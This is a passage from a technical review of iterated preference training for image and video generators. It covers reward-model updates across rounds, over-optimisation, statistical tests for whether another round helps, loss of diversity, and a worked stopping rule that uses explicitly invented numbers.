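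The formula does not apply to loops that keep one scorer, such as those used for TangoFlux and Janus-Pro. The log k term arises because each round begins at the steep start of a new reward model's curve. With a fixed scorer, each new round continues along the same curve, even if the developers make fresh pairs and replace the reference model. The formula also does not apply to SAIL, because the generator itself produces its new labels.

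### Four rounds with a retrained reward model

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran such a loop on a language model with 410 million parameters. In each of four rounds, the current model wrote pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and a gold reward model with 7 billion parameters chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers trained a new proxy reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, then used reinforcement learning to optimise the language model for that proxy's reward. They ran nearly every version of the experiment with eight random seeds.

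Over-optimisation decreased with each round. In round one, the gold reward collapsed below zero once the KL divergence passed about 200. By round four, it stayed positive at that divergence in the versions that restarted from the base model each round. Most versions improved little after the third round, and a small gap between proxy and gold rewards remained after the fourth.

Training each proxy on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. The fourth proxy then had four times as much data as the first, which explains part of its advantage. But proxies trained only on the latest comparisons had no more data than the first and still prevented the collapse, so fresh comparisons also helped. Averaging the scores of all the proxies did no better than using the latest one, at least with proxies of this size.

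The most reliable method restarted the language model from the base model each round and used the previous round's model only to write answers for the new proxy to learn from. Restarting limits how far the model can improve because it discards the earlier training.

Models that continued from the previous round over-optimised again in round two, and their average gold reward stayed at or below zero in rounds three and four, even though each round had a new proxy. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the answers. Starting each round from a point between the previous round's initial and final models gave steady improvement but could not rescue the worst runs.

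The same loss of variety could occur in image loops, which usually continue from the latest generator. Restarting from the original generator while keeping all the comparisons would avoid it, but would require repeating the training. The evidence comes from small language models and simulated preferences, so it does not show how many rounds an image generator could use.

### Alternating updates for video generators

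*Dual-IPO* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training a video generator and updating its scorer, a vision-language model first trained on 6,000 human-labelled pairs. In each round, the generator makes eight videos per caption, and the scorer picks the best and worst. The generator then trains on about 100,000 such pairs with Diffusion-DPO, plus ordinary training on the winners and on real videos.

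During training, the researchers monitor the loss and scores on VBench, a benchmark that rates videos on 16 aspects, such as smoothness of motion and agreement with the prompt. If VBench scores drop or the loss becomes abnormal, they update the scorer, rescore the videos and build new pairs.

The scorer generates most of its own training labels. It judges each pair several times, takes the majority answer and discards uncertain cases. It then trains on these labels and the original human ones. The researchers accept the new version only if it agrees with people on at least 75% of test pairs and does not lower the generator's VBench scores.

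The table shows their results for CogVideoX-2B, a generator with 2 billion parameters. The total combines the quality and prompt-agreement scores, with four times as much weight on quality.

| Generator | VBench total | Quality | Agreement with prompt | Aesthetic quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 80.91 | 82.18 | 75.83 | 60.82 |
| Round 1 | 81.69 (+0.78) | 82.87 | 77.01 | 61.55 |
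| Round 2 | 82.42 (+0.73) | 83.53 | 77.97 | 62.35 |
| Round 3 | 82.74 (+0.32) | 83.92 | 78.00 | 62.31 |

The gain halved in round three, when the scores for prompt agreement and aesthetics stopped rising. Elsewhere, the paper lists the round-two totals as the result of three rounds of DPO, so the round numbers may not be exact.

A comparison in the fourth round gives the most direct evidence for updating the scorer. The VBench total fell from 82.74 to 82.33 with the old scorer and rose to 82.91 with an updated one. The difference of 0.58 is almost as large as the gain from an early round, but the paper does not report repeated runs. The researchers also used VBench to decide when to update the scorer, whether to accept the update and when to stop, so it is not an independent test here.

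Their user study compared the tuned CogVideoX-2B with the original. People preferred the tuned version for prompt consistency, motion and realism, although they judged 40.5% of the prompt-consistency comparisons a tie. The study did not compare versions trained with and without scorer updates, so it supports the method as a whole rather than the scorer updates specifically.

The customised scorer matched 81.3% of human choices, compared with 68.4% for VisionReward, the best of three existing scorers. But using it improved the generator only slightly more. After one round of DPO, the VBench total was 81.54 with the customised scorer and 81.31 with VisionReward.

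Gains can level off abruptly. The total score of another generator, Wan-1.3B, rose from 84.26 to 86.28 in three rounds, then to 88.32 after what the paper describes as five. The average gain per round was 0.67 over the first three rounds and 1.02 over the next two. One more round raised the total only to 88.33, while the scorer's own reward continued to rise.

Yang and colleagues suggest that the scores levelled off because of the reward's design, the limited range of qualities that video metrics cover, and perhaps the capacity of small generators. Over-optimisation could also explain why the reward rose while the benchmark score stayed flat, and the paper reports no human comparison of the last two rounds to settle the question. Yang and colleagues chose not to adjust the reward to favour the aspects of VBench with the most room for improvement, because that could raise the score without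 making better videos.

*CoRe* (2026), another method for video generators, updates the scorer much more often, training it for five to ten steps for every step of the generator. The gap between the scores of generated and real videos grew during training with a fixed scorer but stayed near zero with CoRe. A small gap can also mean that the scorer no longer separates real from generated videos, so the method adds a term that pulls the features of generated videos towards those of good real ones.

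*Seedance 1.0* (2025), a technical report on a video generator, favours updating the scorer and generator in alternating rounds and calls this more stable and controllable than updating the scorer continuously. Separate rounds also let developers test a new scorer before the generator trains on it.

### A scorer that takes the stage of training as an input

*HPSv3++*, released in June 2026, prepares the scorer in advance for later stages of training. A small network estimates the generator's capability from its images, and the developers supply the stage of training as a number from 0 to 1. The estimate and the number both change how the scorer converts an image's features into a score.

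The method addresses the narrowing spread of scores, which matters because the gain from a round depends on how much the rewards vary. During reinforcement learning, the images for each prompt became more alike, and the typical spread of their HPSv3 scores fell from 1.07 to 0.82. With HPSv3++, the spread rose from 1.23 to 2.67.

The researchers first trained the scorer on new human comparisons of images from Qwen-Image, a much stronger generator than most of those behind the older data. To preserve what the scorer had already learned, they removed the part of each update that conflicted with the older comparisons. The spread of the scorer's scores rose from 2.79 to 5.63 on Qwen-Image pictures, but only from 3.53 to 3.65 on Stable Diffusion 1.5 pictures. The researchers took this as evidence that a scorer spreads its scores more widely when it has been well trained on that kind of image.

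A second stage added unlabelled images from several generators and from different points in training. For these images, the loss includes the term $-\log(1+s)$, where $s$ is the spread of scores within a prompt's group. A wider spread lowers the loss, but by less and less as $s$ grows. The scorer could still lower its loss by exaggerating every difference, so other terms limit the spread to between 0.85 and 1.15 times the first-stage scorer's spread at the start of training, and between 1.10 and 1.60 times at the end.

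A wider spread is not necessarily more informative. Doubling every score would double the spread without changing the order of the images, so DPO would train on exactly the same pairs. Accuracy on HPSv3's dataset stayed at about 77.5% when the researchers trained the scorer to widen the spread, and fell from 77.3% to 75.5% when they trained it to narrow the spread. Widening the spread therefore seems to preserve accuracy rather than improve it.

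The complete second stage improved the scorer's ranking of images from the same generator, which a loop requires. Accuracy on pairs of Qwen-Image pictures rose from 74.7% to 79.1% for aesthetics and from 79.8% to 88.1% for agreement with the prompt. This stage included several other changes, so the spread term may account for only part of the gain.

The researchers then trained three generators for 500 steps of reinforcement learning, using either HPSv3 or HPSv3++ as the scorer. The GenEval scores for SDXL are far higher than those in other papers, so they are comparable only within this table.

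| Generator | Scorer | GenEval before | Best GenEval | GenEval at step 500 | CLIPScore at step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SDXL | HPSv3 | 86.9% | 87.1% | 80.3% | 0.2926 |
| SDXL | HPSv3++ | 86.9% | 87.3% | 83.1% | 0.2925 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3 | 87.0% | 89.3% | 82.5% | 0.2629 |
| FLUX.1-dev | HPSv3++ | 87.0% | 90.8% | 90.3% | 0.2459 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3 | 94.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.2761 |
| Qwen-Image | HPSv3++ | 94.7% | 97.6% | 96.8% | 0.2609 |

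On FLUX.1-dev, HPSv3++ prevented most of the late fall in GenEval. On SDXL it only reduced the fall, and on Qwen-Image the final results were about the same. CLIPScore on FLUX.1-dev started at 0.2705 and fell further with HPSv3++ than with HPSv3, so the two metrics lead to different conclusions about whether prompt alignment improved.

Twelve people compared Qwen-Image pictures from the two training runs on 100 prompts and preferred those from the HPSv3++ run 77.5% of the time. The researchers found the visual differences less obvious under gentler training settings. They warn that generators can still exploit the new scorer, for example through subtle structural errors or highly repetitive patterns. They did not test the scorer in repeated rounds of DPO, where developers would have to decide which stage number to give each round.

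### The cost and risk of each kind of update

Fresh human labels provide evidence about what people prefer, including which new defects bother them. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of preference training for language models, describes collecting these labels in every round as effective but expensive and slow.

The number of comparisons needed varies. Gao and colleagues found that reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. Using four times as much data helped, but making four passes over the same data did not. Wolf and colleagues, however, obtained useful proxies from comparisons on only 1,000 instructions per round. Keeping old comparisons reduces the number of new ones needed. *Seedream 2.0* (2025), a report on an image generator, similarly describes collecting labels on images from several versions and models to make its scorers more adaptable.

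Updating the scorer by self-labelling takes far less computation than training the generator. In Dual-IPO, a scorer update takes about one day on eight GPUs, whereas a round of generator training takes about two weeks on 128. If the GPUs are comparable, the update adds less than half a percent to the computation in a round.

The scorer and generator may come to share blind spots. If the scorer fails to penalise distorted hands, for example, its new labels will repeat that error, and training on them may reinforce it. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) concludes that such loops still need outside human preferences, as SAIL did. It also describes methods that train the scorer against the generator's latest exploits, but these too need an outside standard for what counts as an exploit.

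The human check in Dual-IPO reduces this risk but has a low threshold. A scorer that starts at 81.3% agreement could lose six percentage points and still pass. If the test set is fixed, as the paper describes, it will represent the generator's output less well as training continues.

A conditioned scorer requires most of the work at the beginning. For HPSv3++, the researchers generated more than 1.1 million images, and annotators supplied about 309,000 comparisons before filtering. Other developers can then use the scorer without collecting new labels. But its training covered only certain generators and stages, and could not include new defects that appear during a loop. Having people label a sample of each round's images could reveal such defects.

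Updating the scorer also means that scores from different rounds can't be compared directly, because a higher average may come from a shift in the scale rather than from better images. Developers can avoid this by saving images from every round and scoring them all with the same version of the scorer. With HPSv3++, they would also need to use the same stage number for every image.

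## Deciding whether another round is worth it

A slightly higher average score does not prove that the last round helped, even when the same version of the scorer has rated the images from every round. The test covers a limited sample of prompts, and a different sample would give a slightly different average. SPIN-Diffusion's third round, for example, raised PickScore by only 0.046, from 21.957 to 22.002.

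### Comparing rounds on the same prompts

The standard error of an average measures how much the average would typically change if the researchers drew new test prompts. It is $s/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ prompts whose scores have standard deviation $s$, and $s\sqrt{2/n}$ for the difference between two averages from separate sets of $n$ prompts. Wu and colleagues rescored the released SPIN-Diffusion generator on the 500 Pick-a-Pic test prompts and found a PickScore standard deviation of 1.38. With that standard deviation, the standard error of a difference would be 0.087, nearly twice the gain.

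That figure is too pessimistic, because Yuan and colleagues tested every round on the same prompts and with the same random seed. Some prompts score higher than others whichever generator draws them, and this variation cancels when researchers compare the two rounds prompt by prompt. If $d_i$ is the change in score for prompt $i$ and $\bar d$ the average change, the paired standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i (d_i-\bar d)^2}{n(n-1)}}$$

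*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives this formula for two models that answer the same questions. If the scores from the two rounds have the same standard deviation $s$ and a correlation of $\rho$, the formula simplifies to about $s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)/n}$. Yuan's paper does not give the correlation, so the table assumes 0.8 and also shows the lowest correlation at which the gain would reach two standard errors. If a round changed nothing, a difference of at least two standard errors would appear only about 5% of the time.

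| Test prompts | Third-round gain | Standard error, separate prompts | Standard error, same prompts | Correlation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from Pick-a-Pic | 0.046 | 0.087 | 0.039 | 0.93 |
| 3,200 from HPSv2 | 0.042 | 0.030 | 0.014 | 0.52 |

Judging by the Pick-a-Pic prompts alone, the third round could easily have had no effect. The gain is almost the same size on the larger set, but it is three standard errors at a correlation of 0.8, so it is probably real. These estimates are approximate because the standard deviations describe ordinary images, while SPIN-Diffusion's averages come from the best of five.

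A real gain can be too small to matter. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a PickScore difference of 0.046 means people would choose the third-round image about 51.1% of the time. Confirming a preference this small with human votes would take roughly 15,000 comparisons.

Developers can work out beforehand how many prompts they need. To have an 80% chance of detecting a PickScore gain of 0.05, they would need about 2,400 prompts if both generators used the same ones and their scores had a correlation of 0.8. If the generators used separate prompts, each would need about 12,000. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, includes this kind of calculation because many standard test sets are too small to detect the improvements that papers report.

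### Several images per prompt, several metrics

Making more images per prompt reduces the standard error less than it seems to, because images of the same prompt tend to score alike. Suppose a generator makes five images for each of 500 prompts. If scores for the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average PickScore is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be if all 2,500 images were independent, so the standard error is 0.048 rather than 0.028. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found that allowing for groups of related questions could more than triple the standard error in tests of language models. The simplest remedy is to average the image scores for each prompt, then apply the paired formula to those averages.

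Testing many metrics makes false positives more likely. A team that checks five metrics after each of four rounds makes 20 comparisons. If no round changes anything and the metrics are independent, there is still a 64% chance that at least one comparison passes the usual 5% test. Holm's method corrects for this by requiring the smallest p-value (the probability of so large a difference by chance) to be below 0.05/20, the next below 0.05/19, and so on until one fails. *evalci* applies the correction to every comparison, including those the user might not have reported. Choosing one main metric before training starts avoids most of the problem.

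### Win rates and pass rates

SPIN-Diffusion's win rate against the original generator, judged by the average of the four scores, rose from 90.0% to 91.6% in the third round. A win rate $p$ on $n$ prompts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 1.3 points for each of these figures. If the two rounds had been tested on different sets of prompts, the difference between them would have a standard error of 1.8 points, which is larger than the 1.6-point gain.

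Since the prompts were the same, the number of prompts whose result changed is more informative. Wins rose by eight, from 450 to 458. If eight losses became wins and no other result changed, a split that one-sided would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. If 20 losses became wins and 12 wins became losses, a split at least as uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. The paper gives only the totals, so readers can't tell how many results changed. The win rate against the original model also had little room to rise, since only 50 prompts were left to win after round two. Comparing each round directly with the previous one avoids this limit.

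A generator makes four images for each of GenEval's 553 prompts, or 2,212 in all. The overall score is the average of six category scores, with between 80 and 100 prompts per category, and the standard error has to allow for this averaging. For Janus-Pro's fourth round, it is about 0.8 points if all the images are independent. *GenEval* reports that changing the random seed alone moves the overall score with a standard deviation of about one point. The difference between two rounds with different seeds would then have a standard error of about 1.4 points, about twice the 0.71-point fall that Tong and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

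The four rounds all had overall GenEval scores between 77.31 and 78.16, too close to favour any one of them. The nine-point fall in the position category after the first round is harder to dismiss as noise. Its standard error is about 3.2 points if the images are independent, but could be twice that if the four images for a prompt usually pass or fail together.

These standard errors don't account for differences between training runs, but repeating only the training step is a fairly quick way to check for them. In one round on Janus-Pro, generating the images took 1.51 hours, scoring them took 0.83 hours and training took 0.67 hours, so training again on the same pairs would add about 22% to the round's total time.

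### The bias from keeping the best round

Developers often run several rounds and keep the one with the highest test score. That score tends to be too high, because chance probably raised it. If the rounds are all equally good, the highest score will be on average 1.03 standard errors above their true level with four rounds, and 1.54 with ten.

A lucky draw of prompts raises every round's score together, so only the noise that differs between rounds affects which one scores highest. With 500 Pick-a-Pic prompts and a correlation of 0.8 between rounds, this noise has a standard error of about 0.028 in PickScore. Choosing the best of four equally good rounds would therefore add about 0.03 to the reported score, and choosing the best of ten would add about 0.04, close to the 0.046 that SPIN-Diffusion gained in its third round.

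Choosing the round on one set of prompts and reporting its score on another keeps the choice from inflating the score. Yuan and colleagues did this for the ordinary fine-tuning baseline they compared with SPIN-Diffusion. They saved a version every 500 steps and used Pick-a-Pic's validation prompts to choose the one from step 2,000. Wu and colleagues chose a similar baseline by its PickScore on the test prompts themselves. This inflates the baseline's score, so their own method's lead in PickScore is probably slightly larger than reported.

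Using separate prompts to choose a round and to evaluate it keeps lucky scores in the first set from inflating the result, but it doesn't remove the scorer's errors. If the same scorer is used for both steps, the choice will still favour a round in which the model has learned to exploit those errors.

Continuing for as long as the score rises is a poor rule, because a round that achieves nothing will still raise the measured score half the time. Training that has stopped improving the model could easily continue for another round or two.

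### Other ways to spend the compute

Another round also has to be better than other uses of the same compute. Tong and colleagues compared three ways to use more compute on Janus-Pro: more rounds, more prompts in a single round, or more images per prompt.

| Training | Hours | T2I-CompBench | Without spatial category | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One round, four images per prompt | 2.99 | 53.90 | 59.62 | 77.31 |
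| Two rounds | 5.99 | 55.07 | 59.27 | 77.63 |
| Twice as many prompts | 5.97 | 54.12 | 58.33 | 78.88 |
| Eight images per prompt | 5.33 | 55.17 | 58.91 | 79.24 |
| Three rounds | 8.98 | 55.19 | 59.22 | 78.16 |
| Three times as many prompts | 9.01 | 54.30 | 59.19 | 79.25 |
| Twelve images per prompt | 7.66 | 54.39 | 58.96 | 77.84 |

The GenEval score for eight images is the average of the six category scores. This average is consistent with the 1.52% gain over the untrained model that the researchers describe, but the overall score in their table is a misprint. The paper gives the time for a single round in GPU-hours but also says that the times come from eight A100 GPUs. Three rounds therefore took either about nine or about 72 GPU-hours, but the ratios between the options are the same either way.

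The researchers conclude that extra rounds improve T2I-CompBench scores most, and that even one extra round beats tripling the prompts. When both options use triple the compute, three rounds lead by 0.89 points, but nearly all of that comes from the erratic spatial category. Without that category, three rounds scored 59.22 and three times as many prompts scored 59.19. More prompts gave a GenEval score 1.09 points higher, which is also within the noise. The experiment therefore doesn't show which option is better. It also doesn't show that tripling the compute was worthwhile, since a single ordinary round had the highest score outside the spatial category.

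The choice of training method made a larger difference. GRPO, an online reinforcement learning method, used about as much compute as one round of DPO with the same scorer. It scored 54.56 on T2I-CompBench without the spatial category, five points lower than DPO, but 79.18 on GenEval, about two points higher.

Another round costs far more for large video generators. A round of Dual-IPO took about two weeks on 128 GPUs, or 43,000 GPU-hours, which is about 1,800 times as much as a round on Janus-Pro, even on the higher reading of Tong's figures. Yang and colleagues also trained with DPO without renewing either the pairs or the scorer, and the VBench score rose briefly and then fell, so more training without new information can be harmful as well as expensive.

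At the speed of Tong's training runs, generating one image for each of 2,400 test prompts would take about ten minutes, while a round of training takes three hours. There is little reason to test on only 500 prompts before deciding whether to run another round.

### Loss of variety

A generator can keep gaining on every preference score while its pictures grow more alike. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes tuned generators that score highly but use a single style or over-expose nearly every picture. It attributes this to over-optimisation along the scorer's biases and proposes correcting the score while keeping the scorer frozen. It also introduces DivGenBench, a benchmark for measuring the severity of this collapse.

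*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes this loss of variety from semantic collapse, in which the content becomes unrecognisable. It checks for semantic collapse with HPSv2, ImageReward and PickScore, and for lost variety with LPIPS and DreamSim, another learned measure of how similar two images look. Some runs also train on HPSv2, so only ImageReward and PickScore are independent checks for semantic collapse in those runs.

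Diversity can fall before the scores show a problem. Lee and colleagues took their results for DDPO and DRaFT from the last saved version before over-optimisation. By then, diversity measured with LPIPS had fallen from 0.65 to 0.48 for DDPO and 0.46 for DRaFT. Their own method, DAV, kept more diversity when they added a penalty for moving away from the original generator (0.58 instead of 0.53). The penalty also raised ImageReward from 0.95 to 1.13 but lowered the aesthetic score from 8.04 to 6.99.

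These methods optimise a score directly, so the losses may be smaller in a DPO loop that trains on pairs. But the measurement is easy enough to include after every round. LPIPS between images of the same prompt can miss a style that spreads across all prompts, because a generator could vary the composition and still over-expose every image. Tracking average brightness and colour saturation over the whole test set would help catch this.

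### Asking people to compare adjacent rounds

Human judgement is the most direct way to check whether a late round helped, but researchers seldom use it to compare successive rounds. The human tests of TangoFlux, POET and Dual-IPO covered only the finished systems, and the HPSv3++ test compared two scorers. Testing only the finished system can miss a harmful late round, because a generator can beat the original comfortably even if its last two rounds made it worse.

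Wu and colleagues' study design would need changes before it could be used to decide whether another round is worth it. They collected 35 votes on each of 60 prompts and counted a prompt as a win if most voters preferred their generator. Their generator won 56.7% of prompts against a strong DPO baseline. With only 60 prompts, this figure has a standard error of 6.4 points, so the two generators could be equally good.

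Spreading the same 2,100 votes over 700 prompts, three to a prompt, would reduce the standard error to about 1.9 points. A majority of three is less reliable than a majority of 35, which would pull the result somewhat towards 50%, but for adjacent rounds the benefit of extra prompts usually outweighs this. Wu's team also showed voters the image with the middle PickScore out of five, which is worth keeping because it prevents either generator from benefiting from an unusually good picture.

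### A stopping rule

To compare rounds fairly, developers should use the same learning rate, β, and number of steps, prompts and images per prompt in each. Otherwise a smaller gain may only reflect gentler training, as in SPIN-Diffusion's third round. They should also keep the sampling settings the same, especially the guidance scale, and record the following after every round.

| Measurement | Reason to record it |
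|---|---|
| Training score | If it does not rise, the round may not have trained properly |
| Held-out scorer | A fall while the training score rises is a warning of over-optimisation |
| Prompt-alignment benchmark | Preference scorers can overlook wrong counts, colours and positions |
| Share of images with visible defects, or FID | Scores can rise while hands and textures get worse; counting defects needs far fewer images than FID |
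| Diversity | Variety can fall while every score rises |
| Distance from the original generator | A tiny gain means less if the generator hardly moved |

The team should write down its stopping rule before the first round, when nobody has a result to defend. For example, people might compare images from each new round with images from the previous one on 800 prompts, with one vote per prompt. If the two rounds are equally good, the new round's win rate has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

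- If people prefer the new round on at least 53.5% of prompts, the team adopts it and runs another.
- If they prefer it on fewer than 50%, the team discards it and stops.
- If the result falls in between, the team collects votes on 1,600 new prompts and adopts the round only if it wins at least 52.5% of those.
- The team also stops if diversity falls below 0.55, or if prompt alignment drops more than three points below its best level.

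The second test uses only the new votes, because adding votes to a borderline result until it passes would make a false success more likely. Under the voting rules, a round that changes nothing has about a 3.5% chance of adoption, and one that people truly prefer 55% of the time has a 99% chance. If the true preference is 52%, the chance is only about 43%, so a team that cares about gains that small needs more votes.

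The results below are invented. The training score is PickScore, and the held-out scorer is ImageReward.

| Measurement | Original | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PickScore | 21.00 | 21.40 | 21.62 | 21.75 | 21.86 |
| ImageReward | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Prompt alignment | 60.0% | 64.5% | 66.2% | 65.6% | 64.0% |
| Images with visible defects | 22% | 17% | 15% | 15% | 19% |
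| Diversity (LPIPS) | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Distance from original (error difference) | 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 |
| People prefer it to the previous round | – | 64.0% | 57.0% | 51.9% | 46.0% |

Rounds one and two pass easily. Round three is ambiguous because ImageReward rises slightly, alignment falls by 0.6 points, and the human preference rate is only about one standard error above 50%. The team therefore runs the second test, and people prefer round three on 53.1% of the new prompts, which is just enough to adopt it.

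Round four fails because people prefer the images from round three and diversity has fallen below the limit. PickScore still rose by 0.11, nearly as much as in round three, so a team watching only this training score would have adopted round four and continued. A team that stopped at the first fall in prompt alignment would have wrongly rejected round three over a drop of 0.6 points.

The team goes back to the round-three generator and tests it once against the original, on prompts not used in any earlier decision. In round four, PickScore rose, but ImageReward fell, defects increased and people preferred the earlier images, which together suggest over-optimisation. Running the same round again would probably not help. Before spending more on training, the team should find out which defects raise PickScore, and then change the scorer or the pairs.
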